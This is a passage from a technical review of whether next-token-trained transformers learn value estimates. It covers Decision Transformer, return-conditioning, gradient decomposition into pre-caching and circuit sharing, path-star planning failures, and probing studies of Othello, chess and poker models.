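This suggests that we can get good play from a predictor by stating at the start that the player won, then making the moves it predicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method in *Decision Transformer*. Before each state and action in the training data, they inserted the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions. To use the model, they entered the return they wanted and subtracted each reward as it arrived.

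One test of Decision Transformer was a game in which the agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. On the same data, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in 1.6%, and Conservative Q-Learning, an established temporal-difference method, in 13.3%. Behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes did as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1%, so knowing which episodes had succeeded was enough to explain the result in this game.

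Chen and colleagues also trained a version to predict returns as well as actions. Its estimated chance of success changed in response to events during an episode, and its attention concentrated on moments such as picking up the key. Training on sequence prediction had produced a working value estimate. But the researchers had put the returns in the data, so this is closer to supervised training on value labels than to predicting moves alone.

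Asking for a high return works only under certain conditions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues proved that this gives near-optimal behaviour if the environment is almost deterministic, the data contains the requested return often enough, and the user requests the right return (*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, 2022). The two-move game doesn't meet the first condition, because chance decides who wins after the second move. Asking for a win there raises the success rate from 40% to 61%, but going right and pushing wins 90% of the time.

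Much of the shortfall comes from the first move. The model goes left 62.5% of the time because the original player won more often from Left. But the model, when asked for a win, wins 70% of games from Right and only 56% from Left. The Bayes formula uses the original player's values, which do not change when the later moves improve. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end using Bellman equations, would account for the improvement.

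Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that conditioning on returns cannot generally combine the good parts of different episodes into a better episode. Even in a deterministic environment, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because episodes with a high enough return may be extremely rare.

Luck causes another problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and gambles that pay less on average. One gamble sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. In the paper's data, a third of the episodes that paid 1 had used this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because the model already correctly predicts the choices made in episodes that paid 1.

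Paster and colleagues' solution was to sort the episodes into groups that carried no information about lucky events, and to replace each episode's return with its group's average. This average is a value estimate. The change raised scores, out of a maximum of 1, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also uses action values to guide models conditioned on returns.

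These failures come from how the model chooses actions rather than how it forecasts results. A model could give every result its correct probability and still choose a risky action when asked for a win.

### Knowing more than the author

Someone who records the result of a game has seen how it ended, but a model predicting the result has only the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that this kind of gap can make predicting text much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, whereas whoever wrote the list only had to multiply. Predicting which mistake a person will make can also take knowledge that the person lacks.

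If so, a predictor could benefit from exceeding the abilities of the people who wrote its training text. The best possible forecast of an amateur chess game might require judging the position better than either player can, as well as knowing how amateurs go wrong.

The argument is correct about the lowest possible loss, but real networks stop well short of that, so it gives little information about them. Imagine playing rock-paper-scissors after seeing an encrypted copy of the opponent's choice. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random. A network with limited capacity gains most from the predictions that are easiest to improve. The easiest way to predict a player's systematic mistake may be to copy the reasoning behind it, without working out the better move.

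A network that predicts amateurs will make amateur moves, however well it judges positions, unless the prompt makes stronger moves more likely, for example by saying that White won.

### Storing habits or computing values

A predictor can also work without estimating values, by memorizing what people usually do. In the earlier example, a table with the entry "A, 82%" predicts the first move just as well as a model that estimates A's chance of winning at 90% and B's at 30%. For common chess openings, such a table could be very accurate.

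Values become useful when they replace many separate probabilities. With 1,000 positions, two moves in each and ten levels of skill, a table of how likely players are to choose each move needs 10,000 probabilities. If the players choose by a softmax, the same probabilities can be calculated from 1,010 numbers, which are the difference in value between the two moves in each position and a sensitivity to that difference for each skill level. With 20 possible goals, the table needs 200,000 probabilities, while the value-based method needs 20,010 numbers. The saving can be even greater in a maze, because a single map gives the distance to every possible goal.

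A chess game usually reaches a new position within a few dozen moves, and a table of memorised positions can't predict the next move there. Accurate predictions in new positions are therefore some evidence that a network estimates values. They aren't proof, because the network could instead have learned rules such as "recapture when the opponent takes a piece", which don't require estimating anyone's chances. The evidence is strongest where positions are new, goals and skills vary, and people choose deliberately.

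Values may also be harder to compute than good moves. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems in which a small network with a fixed number of layers can represent both the rules of the environment and the best policy, but not the optimal value function. This can happen, for instance, in a game where the player either runs a long program or gives up, and wins only if the program runs and outputs 1. Running the program is never worse than giving up, so the player can always run it, but finding the value requires working out what the program will output.

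Feng and Zhong constructed another class of problems in which the rules are simple to represent but the best policy and its value are both NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for computing them. These results concern exact, optimal values in worst cases, so they do not rule out useful approximations. Predicting people also requires an easier estimate than the optimal value, because whatever estimate guided a person's choice was simple enough for that person to make.

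### What proofs about world models add

A stronger argument would show that a sufficiently capable system must contain particular knowledge, however it learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this type. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. For every goal with up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

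√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof uses bets. Suppose an agent must push in the state Left ten times over repeated games, and commit beforehand to winning either "at most k" or "more than k" of them. A good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 5, and "at most k" from 6 upwards. We can infer from this switch that pushing wins about 60% of the time. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step without us being able to infer anything about these probabilities from its policy.

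The method recovers a model of how the environment responds to actions, not a value function. The two are related, since each bet shows which of two plans has the higher chance of success, and anyone with the model and a goal can calculate values. But Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the agent's policy *encodes* a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies when an environment's transitions can be recovered from value functions. Different environments can have identical value functions for a given goal, so values alone may not be enough to determine how the environment works. In finite deterministic environments, the action values for one typical goal are enough to recover the transitions. In finite environments with chance, recovering them requires action values for goals that span the set of states.

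The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not directly apply to a base model, because it is about agents that succeed and a base model predicts people who often fail. The theorem would apply only if prompts could make the model pursue a wide range of goals competently.

Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. The original proof covers agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to randomised and less general agents. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only good average performance and proves that agents with an incomplete view of their environment must have a form of predictive memory. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. Similarly, next-token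 training rewards a network for tracking someone's prospects only where they affect the text that follows.

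## How the training signal builds features about the future

A person's prospects may not affect the text until many tokens later. For example, a chess player in a slowly worsening position might make ten more ordinary moves before resigning. The loss at each of those moves measures only how well the network predicted that move, so it isn't obvious how training could lead the network to estimate the player's prospects before the estimate is useful for prediction.

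In a transformer, an error in predicting a player's resignation can change what the network computes ten moves earlier. Attention lets the computation at one position read activations from earlier positions, so the prediction of the resignation depends partly on activations at the earlier moves. Training calculates how each weight contributed to the loss (the gradient) by following these connections backwards, so the weight updates can also change how the network computes those earlier activations.

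### Preparing for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations at one position might help predict later tokens. With *pre-caching*, the network computes something that is useful only for later tokens. With *breadcrumbs*, the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" introduced *myopic training* to measure pre-caching. This method blocks the gradient from each position's loss to the activations at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those activations, but training no longer adjusts them to improve later predictions. If the loss is much higher than with ordinary training, pre-caching was substantially improving the ordinary model's predictions.

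Wu and colleagues first tested a task designed to need features computed in advance. At each position, a two-layer network received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when the switch was on. This is much easier if the network computes each sine when the number arrives. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines were never needed, but the error was still lower after ordinary training (0.096) than after myopic training (1.10).

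Models trained on ordinary text showed much less pre-caching. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. Without access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33, so most of the benefit of context survived without pre-caching. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so myopic training may have disrupted features they had already learned. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not measure pre-caching for tokens further ahead than that.

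### Three parts of the gradient

A gap in the loss doesn't show which features depend on pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) presents a way to trace the training signal for a single feature.

Choose a layer and a position i, and let Lⱼ be the loss for the prediction made at position j. Let Sⱼ be the same loss with a *stop-gradient* on the activations at the chosen layer and position. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats those activations as constants. Subtracting the gradient of Sⱼ from that of Lⱼ isolates the part of the signal that passes through them. The full gradient then splits into three parts:

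- **Direct learning**, ∇Lᵢ − ∇Sᵢ, is the signal from predicting the very next token.
- **Pre-caching**, the sum of ∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ over all other positions j, is the signal from later predictions that read the activations at position i.
- **Circuit sharing**, the sum of ∇Sⱼ over all positions, is the signal that does not pass through the chosen activations at all.

The S terms cancel, so the three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. Circuit sharing matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at move 30, the weights that learn to compute it there will tend to compute it at move 20 too, even if nothing uses it at move 20.

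Rofin and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial tasks. In Majority, each sequence starts with ten random tokens, followed by ten drawn from whichever tokens appeared most often among the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, the last ten are drawn from the tokens that most often followed the letter A. Counting tokens, or marking which ones follow an A, doesn't help predict the random tokens.

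The researchers used myopic training to remove pre-caching and *untied training* to remove circuit sharing. Untied training uses one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Probes on the random tokens recovered the relevant features least reliably when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were missing. Every network solved Majority with at least 96% accuracy on the first token that required the answer. On Conditioned Majority, the networks with pre-caching scored at least 99%, but the myopic ones scored only 76%, with or without shared weights. In the intended solution, one layer marks the tokens that follow an A and the next layer counts them. Without pre-caching, the second layer's errors at later positions cannot train the first layer to make the marks.

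### Squares that do not affect the next move

For a more realistic test, Rofin and colleagues used a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction requires only working out which moves are legal. They therefore counted an occupied square as useful if switching the colour of its piece would change the set of legal moves.

Researchers trained the network once and fitted probes for the contents of each square. They then repeated the training run exactly, measuring at each step how much each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of the square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means that part of the gradient helped build the representation.

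| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal was clearly positive only for squares that affected the legal moves. The network still learned the other squares, mostly through circuit sharing and less through pre-caching. Probes read these other squares less accurately than the ones that affected the legal moves, and the difference grew in deeper layers. These results come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

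### Later effects in language models

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much bigger gap than Wu and colleagues found in a far larger network, so model size alone doesn't determine how much pre-caching matters. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well after either kind of training. In the middle layers, one feature that did depend on pre-caching was how far through the story a passage came. This is closer to a value estimate than grammar is, because it describes the state of the whole story rather than the next word.

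Retraining a large model would be too expensive, so the researchers studied the already trained Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. They took about 14,600 features that a separate network had extracted from its activations, deleted each in turn, and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. The ratio ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were especially common at both extremes. The feature with the highest ratio was for class and method definitions in programs, which affect many of the lines of code that follow.

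These ratios describe how the trained model uses its features, not how training produced them. A feature with large delayed effects also doesn't necessarily predict particular words. When Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next, features with mostly delayed effects contributed less than features with immediate ones. They consider this strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why later tokens can be read from a model's activations. An estimate of who is winning could likewise have delayed effects, changing the odds of many later moves without predicting any particular one.

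### What this implies for value estimates

None of these experiments tested value estimates, so applying the three signals to value is an inference. The moves in the Othello games were chosen at random rather than to win, so predicting them didn't require value estimates.

Suppose a transformer learns from records of human chess games. When a player may be about to resign, estimating who is winning improves the next prediction, so the estimate gets a direct training signal. When the next move is a forced recapture, the estimate doesn't improve that prediction, but it could get a pre-cached signal from predictions of later moves that depend on it. It could also get a shared signal, because the weights that estimate the players' prospects before a resignation also operate at the recapture.

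The pre-cached signal may be weak, because a later position can make a fresh estimate from the whole list of moves. An old estimate is worth storing if recomputing it would take too many layers, as with the sines in Wu and colleagues' task, or if the old value is itself informative. For example, comparing the estimates before and after a move would show whether the player had blundered, and therefore how strong the player is. There is no reward until the game ends, so the difference between the two estimates is a TD error. It could be useful to a next-token predictor even though the predictor never trains on rewards.

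Rofin and colleagues' method could test this account. If it is right, probes for value should be more accurate where the evaluation affects the next move, and myopic training should reduce their accuracy most where the evaluation affects only later moves. A positive result would not mean that the network was trying to win, since all three signals reward only accurate prediction.

### A planning task that next-token training fails

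Training can fail to learn a feature even when it would be useful later. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a simple route-finding task. A *path-star graph* has a start node at its centre and several arms leading outwards, one of which ends at the goal. The network receives the start, the goal and a randomly ordered list of connections, and must write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice. To choose correctly, the network has to find the goal in the list and trace its arm back to the start (*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, 2026).

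If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the correct first node has an action value of 1 and every other first node has a value of 0. The task therefore tests whether next-token training can teach a network these values, although Bachmann and Nagarajan do not describe it that way.

The networks tested all did little better than chance, choosing correctly about 20% of the time on graphs with five arms. They included transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each had trained on 200,000 examples until it fitted them perfectly, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced this failure on graphs of several sizes.

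Bachmann and Nagarajan blame *teacher forcing*, the standard practice of giving a network the correct earlier tokens during training. Given one node on the path, the network can find the next by looking up one connection. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. When they supplied a random first node, most of the networks followed its arm outwards almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal.

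Once the network has learned the shortcut, it predicts the later nodes with almost no loss, so those nodes provide almost no pre-caching signal for tracing the path from the goal. The only remaining signal comes directly from the loss on the first node, and a partly correct method doesn't reduce that loss. If the network had to find the right operation for each of five steps from ten candidates, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and the others would score no better than guessing.

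Two changes to the training supported this explanation. The first had the networks give the path in reverse, which made the task easy because only one connection leads back from each node. The second, *teacherless training*, removed the shortcut by replacing the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones. Networks trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not even fit the training data.

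### Whether the objective is at fault

Planning lowers the next-token loss in this task. With five arms to choose from, a network that guesses the first node has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, on that node, while a network that finds the right arm has a loss of zero. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore requires solving the task, but training does not reach that loss.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each path has three nodes, and the prompt ends with the goal followed by the start. In one solution, the first layer copies each token to the next position, so the last position receives the goal. The second layer then finds the goal in the list of connections and reads off the node that leads to it.

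At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions. Huang and colleagues prove that the next-token gradient then turns the first layer's attention away from the preceding token, even though the solution requires attending to it. An extra output that predicts the token after next corrects this, because it reads directly from the first layer and the token it is trained to predict is the goal. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that the two layers train in separate phases, but the researchers found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer.

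On graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data the researchers used. Training to predict two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in optimisation, not in what the network can represent. This fits Blondel and colleagues' point that the chain rule can in principle break any distribution over sequences into next-token predictions. But changing the loss fixed the problem, so the choice of objective still matters in practice.

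Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the next-token loss and changed the task. Asking for the path to a random node on the arm, instead of always the last one, worked. The shortcut was still available, but the network now learned individual steps from short paths and could combine them for longer ones. Training on graphs of different sizes also worked. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is an unusual case with no easier versions to learn from.

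The fixes worked only on small graphs. In settings closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, asking for random nodes succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund also found that networks struggled to match the first and last nodes of an arm even when they didn't have to choose between arms, so the main difficulty may be tracing connections rather than planning.

If Frydenlund is right about easier versions, chess records should be a better source of value estimates than path-star graphs. Chess records contain positions one move from checkmate, two moves away, and so on back to the opening. A network could learn to judge the late positions first and build on those judgements for earlier ones. This is also an inference, and shortcuts such as reading the result off a final checkmate could still interfere.

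*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that next-token training can teach a network to encode information about tokens far ahead. The study measured how much a network's activations reveal about its later output before it starts writing. On artificial grammars, the activations revealed mainly the next few tokens. On long route-finding problems, they also carried substantial information about much later tokens, whether the network was trained to predict one token at a time or several.

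### Training methods that add look-ahead

Several newer methods give the network an explicit signal about later tokens, which it would otherwise get only through pre-caching or sharing. Huang and colleagues used *multi-token prediction*, in which separate outputs each predict a different upcoming token. On logic puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) uses extra learnable tokens to predict later tokens.

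Multi-token prediction does not always solve path-star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, even with four outputs. Only a network that also learned the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the loss unchanged and inserts a later part of the path into the data as a subgoal.

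Other methods work with the network's internal states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on every path-star graph it tested. It also found that several methods that add predictions of later tokens made the network noticeably worse at predicting the next one. The method in *Thinking into the Future* feeds internal states back into the network for several steps before it outputs a token, and trains those states to predict the tokens ahead. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.5% on full-size Sudoku, but only from 18.5% to 21.5% on mazes.

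Reinforcement learning can also help where next-token training struggles. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. When few of the training examples showed the intermediate steps, next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards let the network generalise.

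The look-ahead methods use no reward in their losses, but they go beyond plain next-token prediction. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, already uses multi-token prediction. Even if such a model had never had any reinforcement learning, finding a value estimate in it would therefore not show that next-token prediction alone can produce one.

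## What transformers trained on game records represent

With game records, researchers can choose whether a network learns from random moves, human moves, moves followed by results, or positions that an engine has scored. Networks trained to predict moves learn to represent the board, the players' skill and many of the facts a chess player would use to judge a position. There is much less evidence that they combine those facts into an estimate of who is winning.

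### Othello-GPT and games without goals

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs and flipping each other's, and the player with more discs at the end wins. In 2022 Kenneth Li's team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves. Karvonen (2024) describes two versions in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. One learned from 16 million artificial games sampled uniformly from the tree of possible games, and the other from 132,921 games between people.

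On the artificial games, nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Linear probes failed at first, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues made them work by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" or "white".

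Later studies confirmed and refined this result. *MetaOthello* (2026) used linear probes to read the board from transformers trained on Othello under more than one set of rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edited a network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 test cases. The legal moves the network predicted matched the edited board almost perfectly, even after several edits at once.

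This is strong evidence that the network represents the board, but it is not evidence of a value function. The players in the artificial games move at random, so being ahead or behind has no effect on what they do next.

A probe for the winner might succeed even if the network never added up the discs. The difference in discs is a sum over the squares, so if linear probes can read every square, another linear probe can come close to reading the difference.

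The version trained on human games is more relevant to value, because the players in those games were trying to win. Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they applied the same techniques to it. Karvonen suspected that the dataset was too small and turned to chess, where billions of human games are available.

### A chess model that estimates skill

Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website. The larger had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and the smaller had 8 layers and 25 million. Both read games one character at a time in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and were trained only to predict the next character.

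The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which is rated roughly 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a beginner is about 500 and a grandmaster about 2500. Memorised games can't explain this, because all 100 games in a random sample had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

The earlier study *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used only prompts to test whether a network tracked the board. If the notation gives each move as a starting square and a destination, a prompt can end after the starting square, and the predicted destination indicates which piece the network represents as being there. Karvonen used linear probes. The best one identified the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network of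 the same size. The untrained network's score is high, probably because many squares are empty or still hold their original pieces.

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction representing that piece from the network's activations. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made the network's representation of other pieces less distinct.

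Human games have an extra hidden variable, the players' skill. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. Karvonen then computed a "skill" direction by taking the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The table shows the larger network's win rates against the same Stockfish setting over 5,000 games per condition. In half the conditions, each game began with 20 random moves.

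| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network may treat the random moves as evidence of weak players and so predict more weak moves, which adding the skill direction would correct. The standard position leaves less room for improvement because the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network.

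In the mixture of agents described earlier, this direction would correspond to the choice sensitivity β, which multiplies the action values. Raising β therefore has no effect unless the moves differ in value. The increase from 16.7% to 43.2% is therefore indirect evidence that the network has some way of distinguishing good moves from bad ones. (The decreases are weaker evidence, since many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves stayed legal.)

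Karvonen's network could distinguish strong players from weak ones without estimating anyone's chance of winning. It might have learned a different set of habits for each. Random openings make memorised sequences useless, but a rule such as "don't leave the queen where a pawn can take it" still works. Karvonen did not probe the network for the probability of winning.

### What a weak setting leaves intact

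In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a network when it predicts the moves of weaker players. They used Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human would make, given a chess position and both players' rating bands. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest skill setting and found the best move at its highest.

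Linear probes on Maia-2's activations detected 172 chess concepts, including control of squares, threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king, with an average accuracy of about 96%. Changing the model's skill setting made almost no difference to accuracy. When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, its activations still encode the threat that the beginner overlooks.

They then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, to output the best move. At the lowest setting, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This layer is a linear readout trained on the right answers, so it works much like a probe. The result shows that Maia-2's activations contained the information needed to choose the better move, though not that Maia-2 was using it.

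A second experiment amplified features related to the relevant concept without changing any weights. This raised accuracy at the lowest setting to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. So these features can affect the choice of move.

The results fit the argument that a model may need to represent more than amateurs notice to predict their moves well. But the 172 concepts are only ingredients of an evaluation, and someone could know every threat on the board and still misjudge who will win. Showing that the concepts came from learning to predict moves would also require ruling out the effect of any other training targets that Maia-2 had.

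### Playing better than the training games

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can play better than anyone in its training data by taking a majority vote among those players, so its strength doesn't prove that it has learned which moves win.

Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each plays a different favourite mistake the other 60%. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If it samples moves from these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

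The general argument considers a predictor that matches the average of k experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given move. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. To do better, the predictor has to sample at a low *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the moves that are already most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that it beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable move would also do so.

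This condition fails when the experts share a mistake. If all three players favoured the same mistake, that mistake would have a probability of 60%, and the network would make it every time. In the state Right of the two-move game, a low-temperature copy of the player would always wait, so it would win 10% of games instead of 30%.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games by players rated up to a set limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The network with a limit of 1500 did not play above that level. They attribute this to less varied play among the stronger players, and found that moves in common positions were less varied in that dataset.

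For the network limited to 1000, they also used Stockfish to estimate how much the low temperature helped in each position. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, as they expected if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. They describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond human experts.

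*Transcendence* is also one of the few papers to look directly for value in a network trained on game records. Zhang and colleagues plotted activations from the last hidden layer with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together in two dimensions, and coloured each point by Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. Nearly decided positions tended to fall near each other, which the researchers interpret as a learned representation of reward.

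This evidence is limited because the training records included the result of each game, so the network did not learn from moves alone. As explained earlier, predicting a result token requires an estimate of the players' chances, and the network would need that estimate in its last layer. Zhang and colleagues say that the network never received the reward directly. It never received Stockfish's estimates, but it did receive the game results, which are closely related to them.

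The other problem is game length. When the researchers coloured the same map by length, lopsided positions tended to come from longer games, so a network that tracked only how long a game had lasted could group them together. Length couldn't separate White's wins from Black's, but the map comes with no measure of how well the network separates them. The researchers also didn't probe for win probability or intervene on it.

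### Hand strength in poker

Poker is a useful test because players can't see each other's cards. Their decisions depend on *equity*, the share of the pot they can expect to win given what they know. Equity is much closer to a value than a chess piece's position is. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em.

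Each simulated player had a randomly chosen style, such as a tendency to bluff or raise, and decided what to do partly from an estimate of equity, so the data came from agents that used value estimates. The researchers removed some tokens from the record and had the model supply them later. Unlike in ordinary next-token prediction, the model could therefore use what happened afterwards to fill a gap.

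Linear probes identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy, and nonlinear probes did so with 98%. Rank follows directly from the visible cards, so this is similar to reading a chessboard. Rarer hands, such as flushes, did not occur often enough to test.

To test for equity, the researchers hid every player's private cards except the first player's and trained a nonlinear probe. Its predictions correlated with equity estimates from simulations at 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The probe was most accurate on the earliest layers and became less accurate in later ones.

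Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what is relevant to predicting tokens. But these players chose their actions using equity, so an estimate of it should be relevant. Alternatively, the early layers may mainly contain the cards, and the nonlinear probe may compute their strength itself. The study doesn't compare the trained model with an untrained one, which would help distinguish these explanations. It also reports no interventions, so there is no evidence that the model uses equity to predict what players do.

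The paper's theory gives a clearer idea of what to look for. Let b(s) be the probability of each possible full state s, including the hidden cards, given everything seen so far. For fixed policies, the probability of a future event F is

P(F | history) = Σₛ b(s) v(s)

where v(s) is the probability of F if the true state is s. If F is "player one wins the hand", then v(s) is the value of that state, and the sum is its value to someone who can't see the other cards. For example, if player one would win 90% of the time against one possible hand and 20% against another, and the two have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the value is 0.62.

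If a model stored b(s) directly in its activations, a linear probe could therefore read the value. Kamel and colleagues used a nonlinear probe for equity, so their result doesn't test this prediction. They also found triangular patterns in the activations that resemble the geometry of such beliefs, but left the question of whether the patterns represent beliefs to future work.

### Networks with value in the training data

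Networks trained explicitly to predict value offer a comparison. Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of the same nine-million-parameter transformer on positions from a million chess games, with targets calculated by Stockfish. One version learned to predict the value of each position, another the value of every legal move, and the third only the best move. The Elo columns show how many points stronger each version was than the one that learned best moves.

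| Training target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Elo advantage, same games | Elo advantage, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Action values provide more training data, because a position has about 30 legal moves and each is a separate example. When Ruoss and colleagues trained every network on 40 million examples, the networks that learned action values and state values did equally well. The network that learned best moves was still about 250 Elo points behind, equivalent to scoring about 20% in a match.

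Ruoss and colleagues' main explanation is that a best-move label leaves out most of what Stockfish calculated. Suppose the two best moves win 80% and 79% of the time in one position, and 80% and 5% in another. The label names only the best move in both positions, although choosing the other move is a serious mistake only in the second. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close much of the gap. Human game records contain some of the missing information, because people divide more evenly between two moves that look equally good, but each record shows only one choice per position.

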